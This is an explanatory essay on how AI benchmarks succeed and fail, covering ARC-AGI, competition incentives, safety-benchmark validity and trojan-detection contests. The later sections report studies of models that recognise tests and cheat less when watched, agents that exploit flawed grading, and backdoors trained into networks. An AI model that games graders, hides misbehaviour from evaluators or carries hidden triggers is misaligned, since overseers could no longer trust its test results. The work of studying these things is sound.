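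Even so, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say that models are overfitting to both sets of puzzles. The private puzzles resemble the public ones, so a model trained on enough public material can become good at this type of puzzle in particular, even if nobody has leaked the answers. Their evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The organisers gave it the grids as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, but it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This strongly suggests that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score, and Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't measure the effect or tell whether it was deliberate.

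Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that, in the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Luck can't explain a rise of 67 points in a year. If the private set still has 120 puzzles, the standard error for a score of about 91% is under three points, so even the best of several hundred equally good entries would gain less than ten points by chance.

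Entrants had to work offline on limited hardware and publish their code, so others can see where the gains came from. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the live leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another step checks and revises their answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single one. The ability to solve new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is therefore real and now available to anyone, but the contest can't show whether it comes from general reasoning or long familiarity with the format.

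### One model, two scores

Changing the format is one way to find out. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal, and their score depends on how few actions they take compared with people. At first the new games seemed to expose a large gap. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stood at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

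Part of that gap came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations instead of losing them. ARC Prize now recognises two setups, which it calls harnesses. The standard harness gives every company the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning between moves.

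| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and most of the rest from Faisal. The higher figure for Fable 5.2 is presumably the adapter score, but ARC Prize's list of results, where it appears, doesn't name the harness.

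The choice of setup changes the winner. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter. The standard harness holds the surrounding software constant, as a comparison of models requires. However, it can put some models at a disadvantage if they rely more than others on reasoning that it discards. The adapter score better indicates what a customer can get from the product, but it now hardly separates three companies' models, which all score between 97% and 100%.

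The adapter is a general way of managing memory rather than a trick for these particular games, and GPT-6 Astra got its 99.9% on games that the organisers had not published. Software written for particular games can fail on others. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported on a hand-built harness that scored 97.1% in a familiar game and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize's testing policy also limits the selective reporting that Singh and colleagues found at Chatbot Arena. ARC Prize doesn't let companies use its tests as a development tool, runs each evaluation once, and publishes the result within 30 days of a model's release, whatever its sponsors prefer. A version that a company tests but never releases seems to fall outside the 30-day rule, so outsiders still can't be sure how many attempts preceded a published score.

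## How competitions steer researchers towards the same methods

A competition influences which ideas people try, even if it has fresh instances, a sound scoring formula, a full record of every attempt and no cheating. An entrant who wants a good rank next year usually does best by slightly changing the latest winning method, and if most entrants do that, most of the field ends up working on versions of one method.

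### Small changes and big ones

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) measured this convergence in 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. For most of the week, entrants could see the code and score of every earlier entry. The researchers compared almost 48,000 entries with whichever entry was leading at the time, and called an entry a tweak if its code closely resembled the leader's and a leap if it was very different.

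Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries and by 16 to one among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was roughly five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But a leap that took the lead improved the score about 11 times as much as a tweak that did, so an average leap contributed perhaps 1.4 to 2 times as much progress as an average tweak.

This calculation is rough because it ignores the extra work that goes into a leap, and because large gains may have been easier early in the week. Still, it shows how interests can diverge. Someone who wants to lead should tweak, while organisers who want the best final program might prefer more leaps. The variety of code fell as each contest went on.

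Academic publishing adds to the pressure. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write in *The Benchmark Lottery* that reviewers of machine-learning papers often complain that a method wasn't tested on some data set or didn't get the best score on it. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. Seven of the eight involve relating two or more pieces of text, which suits the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Dehghani and colleagues think other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged different designs.

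A new approach has to compete with methods that other people have tuned for years. Researchers whose problem has no accepted benchmark can't satisfy reviewers who expect benchmark results, so they have a good reason to work on a different problem.

### Hooker's case for controlled experiments

In *Testing Heuristics*, John Hooker (1995) made the classic case against this way of doing research, before the yearly SAT competitions began. He imagines engineers who learn about structures only by holding contests between complete bridges, each built using everything its designer knew. They could run only a few contests a year and would struggle to learn why one bridge was stronger. Competing programs, like the bridges, differ in many ways at once, so the result shows which is faster but not why.

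Hooker also thinks the choice of test problems favours existing methods. Problems usually enter the literature in a paper about an algorithm that solves them. Once they become standard, an algorithm with different strengths does badly on them, and its inventor may never publish it. Established programs have also had years of polishing. Hooker cites a suggestion that researchers might have dismissed interior point methods, then a new way of solving linear optimisation problems, if they had appeared a couple of years later, after older methods had improved.

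His alternative is the controlled experiment, and his example comes from SAT solving. Many solvers of the time picked a variable, tried setting it to true and then to false, and repeated this on the simplified formula. A branching rule decided which variable to pick. Some rules worked much better than others, and Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations:

- Good rules make it as likely as possible that the remaining formula is satisfiable.
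- Good rules simplify the remaining formula as much as possible.

They built mathematical models of both explanations, used them to predict which rules would do best under each, and tested the rules in otherwise plain solvers. The results refuted the first explanation and were consistent with the second. By the usual standard, the study contributed nothing, because some published solvers were faster.

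Hooker would also choose test problems differently. Suppose a formula's size, its density and one other feature might affect a solver's performance. An experimenter picks three levels of each feature and generates a set of formulas for each of the 27 combinations, and can then vary one feature while holding the others fixed. The formulas need not be realistic. The experimenter counts search steps instead of seconds, so programming skill and hardware hardly matter. Hooker would reserve benchmarks for finished products.

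The main reply is that competitions produce shared code, shared data and honest comparisons, which researchers experimenting separately may not. Other researchers at the time wanted to fix comparative testing rather than replace it. Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995), in *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*, called for reproducible results and full disclosure of test conditions. Hooker himself praised the DIMACS challenges, a series of algorithm contests, for encouraging more responsible testing.

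The later history of SAT solving suggests that competitions and step-by-step tests work best together. The test by Kochemazov and colleagues was close to what Hooker had asked for, and they could do it because the competition had made entrants publish their code. But the competition doesn't reward such studies, and its rankings alone would not have revealed the trouble with incremental solving.

### How deep learning took over

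Machine learning went further than SAT solving in judging research by scores. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace how this happened. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, searched archives, and counted how many of 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 were on each of five approaches to AI.

At first, the common test helped an unpopular idea. In DARPA's first speech contest of this kind, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN competed only against a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, and a year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won clearly. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, makes a similar point about ImageNet in *Perspectives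 on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He says neural networks had a stigma, and the field might have taken many more years to accept them without a striking result on a test that everyone understood.

Several approaches then flourished side by side for about two decades. Koch and Peterson say this was because computers and data sets were small enough for each approach to be reasonably accurate, and because reviewers and theorists valued other qualities besides accuracy. For instance, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could stand out by learning from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced those plots.

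This balance ended after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. AlexNet closely resembled a network from 1989, but its makers trained it on graphics chips and gave it 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. It showed that a larger network with more data could get a higher score, and other methods could not make as much use of the new chips and data. Papers on deep learning, which uses such many-layered networks, multiplied from 2013. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

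Koch and Peterson write that the other approaches "effectively faded away", but the number of papers on them stayed roughly level while the field grew, so the decline was mainly in their share of research. The counts also can't separate the effect of benchmarks from the simpler explanation that deep learning worked better. Koch and Peterson don't claim that benchmarks were the only cause. Large technology companies had the data and computers that deep learning needed, and for them scaling up was a safer investment than looking for a new idea.

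Benchmarks made evaluation faster, since a score is available at once while peer review and theory can take years. In exchange, the field mainly gave up explanation. Large networks are accurate but opaque, and researchers relied on benchmarks even more because nobody could judge these networks well by studying how they worked. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* calls this a symbiosis between benchmarking and deep learning.

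### Fewer data sets

Researchers have also concentrated on fewer tests. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined 26,691 papers on 133 machine-learning tasks, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and the data sets they use. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2*n*(*n* − 1)*x̄*)

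xᵢ is the number of times papers used data set *i*, *n* is the number of data sets, *x̄* is the average number of uses, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of data sets. G is 0 if papers use all the data sets equally and 1 if they use only one. If a task has four data sets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, G is 360 ÷ 600 = 0.6.

That was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Data sets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses across the whole catalogue.

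A shortage of new data sets doesn't explain this concentration. In the median task, 62.5% of the data sets were made for that task, yet in more than half of the tasks, most papers used data sets borrowed from other tasks. Some concentration is healthy, since researchers need a common test to compare results, and good data are expensive. The trend was weaker in language tasks, where even its direction depended on the statistical model. Volunteers compile much of the catalogue, so its coverage is uneven.

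### Different tasks, different winners

Concentrating on a few tests would matter less if any reasonable test gave the same ranking. Dehghani and colleagues checked this with the scores of 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

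The result for image models was similar. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 of them on each of 19 tasks and compared each ranking with the overall ranking. The average rank correlation was about 0.6, so roughly one in five pairs of models came out in the opposite order.

The choice of tasks mostly decides which of several good methods comes first, so these results don't make rankings arbitrary. Forty-nine of the 55 language models never came first on any set of four tasks, and many of the models were variants of the same design, which made close finishes likely. But if everyone builds on the winner, a small difference that depended on the choice of tasks can determine the direction of research for years.

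Both studies predate today's language models. The clearest recent parallel is ARC-AGI-3, where the choice of test setup decided which company's model came first.

According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), many highlighted benchmarks are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. That fits the worry that attention goes to whatever is easiest to score, although it doesn't show whether methods have become more alike. *Position* (2026) draws on the older studies to argue that the field should judge papers by their ideas and by experiments designed to test them, not by small leaderboard gains.

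### When narrowing is a fair price

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* reports an experiment that helps to show when a narrow search is worthwhile. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) randomly divided 733 people into groups that spent two weeks improving a program for solving a biology problem. In some groups, everyone could see and reuse the others' unfinished solutions, while in the rest, solutions stayed private until the end.

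In Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, sharing solutions led to better results at lower cost, but people tried fewer approaches. When solutions were private, more people took part, and they worked harder and tried more approaches but also spent a lot of effort on poor ones, according to an Innovation Growth Lab summary. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the experiment compared only a few large groups and that sharing may not give better results elsewhere. They are more confident in the trade-off itself. The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that early sharing suits problems with a known workable solution, while late sharing may be better if nobody has one yet.

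The secrecy between CASP rounds slowed the spread of good ideas, as AlQuraishi complained, but it may also have kept researchers pursuing more of them.

Concentrating on fewer methods is therefore acceptable if people agree on the goal and the leading method can still improve. Speech recognition met both conditions, since its sponsors wanted accurate transcripts and statistical models kept improving with more data. Protein structure prediction also met them. Koch and Peterson point out that AlphaFold did not explain how proteins fold, but a biologist who needs a structure can still use its predictions.

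It is hard to predict how much a method can still improve. François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that scaling had been giving diminishing returns for years. By 2026, large language models were scoring above 90% on his ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the general approach could improve more than his remark suggested, even if the later gains didn't come from size alone.

Narrowing the range of methods does more harm than good when researchers are still unsure what they are looking for. A benchmark score commits the field to one answer before anyone has good reason to prefer it, and researchers whose work assumes a different answer find it harder to publish.

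### Is alignment ready for shared measures?

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, includes both well-defined and poorly defined problems. The Center for AI Safety argues that a new problem needs a metric to attract researchers, which is a reason to build shared measures now.

Koch and Peterson's history of early AI supports this view, though they don't discuss alignment. From the 1950s to the 1980s, a few leading researchers had generous funding and almost complete freedom. They disagreed about what intelligence was, and one of them, John McCarthy, regretted that they had formed "separate empires" and didn't talk to each other enough. Without a common measure, DARPA's managers judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Much of the funding eventually collapsed. Without shared measures, alignment researchers could likewise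 end up judging work by reputation and confidence, and they may not have thirty years to find out which ideas were wrong. Max Welling, another machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, considers solid benchmarking essential for "keeping us honest".

The same history also supports the opposite case. According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarks let researchers work on tasks that DARPA had chosen without settling what intelligence was. That did little harm in speech recognition, because a good transcript is useful whatever intelligence is. In alignment, the question set aside could be the important one, such as how an honest model differs from one that has learned to look honest, and an easily scored benchmark would draw researchers away from it.

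The arguments of Hooker and of Dehghani and colleagues suggest that such a mistake would be hard to undo. Methods that do well on the accepted problems get published, new methods have to beat them on those problems, and reviewers keep asking for the familiar score even after people find faults in it. Kyunghyun Cho, interviewed alongside Welling, thinks researchers could evaluate their work much better if they stopped "lazily" maximising their number of publications.

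The case for shared measures is stronger where success has a clear meaning, such as finding a flaw that organisers have planted in a model. Hooker's approach fits better for less settled questions, such as what counts as a hidden aim. Researchers using it state a hypothesis, build simple models that differ in one respect, and publish the result even if the method fails. Those experiments can also show what a later benchmark should measure. The danger in waiting is that researchers can go on saying indefinitely that their field isn't ready, as those in early AI more or less did, so anyone who rejects a proposed measure should be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

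## Whether a safety score measures safety

A proposed measure of safety is suspect if more capable models score higher on it regardless of what their developers did about safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues found this problem in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use the title term to mean presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. A company can do this unintentionally by training a larger model and reporting that its safety scores went up.

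### A score for general ability

The method starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each ability benchmark, such as school mathematics. Ren and colleagues rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then compute the table's first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This sum is a model's general ability score. Finally, they compare the order of the models on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using the Spearman correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Without ties, the formula is

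ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | General ability | Truthfulness | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.5 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.5 | 45 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 40 | −1.0 | 30 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 1.0 | 55 | 40 |
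| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 | 70 | 80 |

Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean in both mathematics and reading. Because there are only two columns and they rise together, both weights are 1/√2, so E's ability score is (1.41 + 1.41) ÷ √2 = 2. The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on ability, except that A and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. For resistance to misuse, Σ*d*² is 18 and ρ is 0.1. So a company that trains a sixth, more capable model can expect a high truthfulness score even if it does nothing to improve truthfulness, but it can't expect the same for resistance to misuse.

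Ren and colleagues analyzed the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with general ability is no more distinct from it than one ability test is from another. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.4 low.

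### Which benchmarks tracked ability

These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Intended property | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
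| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Broadly, scores on tests of whether a model knows the right answer correlated with its ability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

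Sometimes a safety score correlates with accuracy because of its formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. Of two perfectly calibrated models, one that is always 60% confident scores 0.24 and one that is always 90% confident scores 0.09, because the second is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

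Honesty also needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because a model can give a false answer either through ignorance or despite knowing better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests what a model believes separately from what it says under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty.

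### What a correlation can't settle

A property that tracks ability can still matter a great deal, and Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They argue that if larger models will improve a property anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. But a correlation of ranks doesn't show how good the best model is. If three increasingly able models fail in 10%, 5% and 2% of cases, the correlation with ability is perfect, but 2% may still be far too high. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

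Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. Their evidence supports this claim less well. It shows that several benchmarks fail to isolate the property they are named after, but the flaw could be in the benchmarks rather than the theory.

The cause of a correlation is also uncertain. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training. The correlation may also depend on which models are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks for AI agents across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The paper also compares capability with how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. That correlation was −0.45 for 21 models and 0.07 for 19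 added later, although the uncertainty is large enough that the underlying relation may not have changed.

Later work on larger sets of models supports several of the original results. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions, without labelling which benchmarks were about safety. It found two main dimensions, which correspond to reasoning and safety. Six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests had absolute correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the safety dimension and at most 0.40 with the reasoning dimension. WMDP was again close to a reversed ability test, with a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. The newest of these models came out in March 2025, so the figures may not hold for models of late 2026.

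Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, also turned out to correlate with reasoning, at 0.85. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly. Desai, Truong and colleagues found the same pattern in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), and they report that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new commercial model.

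### Vague definitions and weak scores

Ren and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, took a wider view by having 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. They looked for signs of construct validity. The commonest faults were these:

- **Contested definitions.** Of the papers that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers dispute. Benchmarks for alignment often had this problem, for instance with "harmlessness".
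- **No measure of chance.** Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- **No case for validity.** Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- **Convenient material.** Many papers reused exams or older data sets. The AIME mathematics contest, for example, forbids calculators, so its numbers are easy to work with, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

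These percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately well in their answers. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper gives no evidence of validity.

Desai and colleagues looked for invalid benchmarks more directly. If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order. Across 53 models, benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly did, but benchmarks of bias or refusal often had correlations near zero or negative. The format sometimes mattered more than the subject. Tests graded by a language model correlated more with each other than with other tests of the same property. The pattern was the same for models from before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" can cover several different things.

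*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that eight safety benchmarks measure three separate things: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. An overall safety score that averages such benchmarks therefore depends on how many of each kind it includes.

Even a clear definition doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong behaviour. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues checked, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether they are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

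F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but it was also among the weakest on science questions, so part of its lead may come from incompetence.

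### Defences that passed weak tests

A test can measure the right property but be too easy. The best-known example comes from research on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. For years, researchers published defences that did well against attacks they had chosen and run themselves. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh partly. Many of these defences had made the usual attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool.

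Standardised evaluation fixed much of this. RobustBench, a leaderboard started in 2020, runs the same set of strong automatic attacks on every entry, so authors no longer choose how hard to test their own defence. It can also list a lower score if someone finds a better attack. A score is still only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack can lower it, and it covers only the kinds of alteration the rules allow.

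Language models have the same problem with jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in one published jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request, but no model had a perfect score averaged over three jailbreaks. A fixed list of attacks also becomes a worse test over time. Ren and colleagues found that results on a fixed set of difficult photographs correlated at 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to attacks computed afresh for each model correlated at −0.42.

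Public contests in which people try to break models keep the attacks up to date. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in November 2026, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Even 0.3% is not very reassuring, because if every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in about 230 attempts.

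### Models that recognise a test

All of these problems would exist even if models behaved the same way in tests as in use. But a model may behave differently in tests if it has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but in 10% of unrecognised tests and real cases. It will misbehave in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of tests. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave in 10% of real cases. More test questions would make the 2.8% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

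Models are getting better at recognising tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results on Claude Opus 4.6 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. What a model writes is therefore a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

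Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In November 2026, peralice put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

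OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect explanations had opposite effects. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

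The two results are compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at the test's purpose, so a model's behaviour may depend on what it infers about that purpose. If so, a test score can be too high or too low, and subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it. Only a comparison with real use can show how far the score applies outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists fixed tests as one approach, alongside having auditors try to provoke failures and monitoring models in training and use.

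### What a public ranking establishes

In December 2026, Gray Swan published safety results for dozens of models. One part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan writes the tests itself, keeps them private to keep them out of training data, and publishes every result. These practices prevent some of the selective reporting and leaked answers that have distorted other leaderboards.

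The large differences are informative because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model can't reach 18.6% without cheating in at least five of them. Small differences are much less informative. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the rest would score 4%, so a single scenario could easily account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Twenty-five scenarios are also few compared with the tasks people give agents. If they were a random sample of those tasks and a model cheated in none of them, it could still be prone to cheating in about 11% of tasks.

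Keeping scenarios private also doesn't prevent a model from recognising a test. On the benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws, and it seems to peralice to exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Its lower cheating rate on the benchmark may come mainly from being better at spotting deliberate traps. It is unknown whether this affects Gray Swan's ranking.

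Finally, the rates count only the cheating that someone detected. The runs that the grading program had marked as cheating looked like false alarms when peralice first skimmed them, because Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. AISI tests its cheating detector on examples that people have found by hand, and still treats its counts as lower bounds. The detector may miss a larger share of the cheating that people haven't found.

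## Finding planted flaws in AI models

Competition organisers plant a flaw in a model by training a defect or secret behaviour into it, so that they know what there is to find. Without a planted flaw, they could not mark an auditor's report as right or wrong, because nobody can measure the hidden aims of an ordinary language model. CASP can score a predicted protein structure because a laboratory has measured the real one. The oldest kind of planted flaw is a *trojan*, or backdoor. A model with a trojan behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and then produces an output that the attacker chose.

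*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) argues for planting trojans because organisers who know the trigger can tell whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is causally correct. It also concedes that not all real bugs resemble trojans, and describes the exercise as a basic sanity check.

Most of these contests follow the same five steps, and a benchmark artefact can enter at each one:

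1. Choose a behaviour. Organisers pick behaviours they can describe and recognise, which may be easier to find than the ones that matter most.
2. Train it in. The extra training changes the model in other ways too, and entrants may detect those changes instead of the behaviour.
3. Check that it is there. Organisers drop models that fail the check, so the contest favours flaws that this kind of check can reveal.
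4. Hand over the model. Entrants often get help that a real auditor would lack, such as labelled examples of other models with flaws planted the same way.
5. Score the findings. Organisers compare the findings with what they planted, so a genuine flaw that they didn't plant can count as a mistake.

### Near-perfect detection in 2022

One track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants which of a set of image-recognition networks contained trojans. The organisers, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, trained 3,000 networks for this track, half of them with trojans, and gave entrants a third of the networks with labels to learn from (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). They tried to make the trojans hard to detect by starting from clean networks and penalising changes that made a network look unusual.

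The competition scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50%, the best existing detector scored 73.7%, and the winning team, Exness, scored 99.98%.

Exness detected trojans without needing to know what they did. It calculated simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer and trained simple statistical models to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues consider this good news for defenders, since it suggests that planting a trojan without leaving large traces in the weights may be difficult. But the organisers made the training and test networks in the same way, so the detector may have learned to recognise traces of their particular procedure. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger doesn't have hundreds of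 labelled examples of that stranger's networks to train a detector on.

Finding out what a trojan responds to was harder. In another track, entrants had to mark the area of the picture that the trigger covered. The overlap between the winner's marked area and the true area was 28.4% of the total area they covered, compared with 6.6% for the best existing method.

A further track reversed the task and asked entrants to build trojans that three detectors would miss. The score was the highest AUROC among the three, and lower was better. This formula was flawed because a detector with an AUROC well below 50% is still informative if its predictions are reversed. Entrants had an incentive to push two of the detectors below 50%, which the organisers had not foreseen. For the final round, the organisers used one of the best evasion methods to build 1,000 new networks. Existing detectors scored between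 49% and 60% on these, but two teams' new detectors scored 100%, so trojans that evade known detectors can still be easy for a new one to find.

TrojAI, a longer programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, tested detectors on many more kinds of model from 2020 onwards. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when comparable reference models are available. On large models, the statistical trace of a trojan becomes too faint for this method to detect. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the trojan, needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

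Moving a method from images to language took significant extra work, and nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be certain the model was clean. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search. The near-perfect scores of 2022 therefore probably depended a good deal on small networks and plentiful labelled examples.

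### Working triggers that nobody planted

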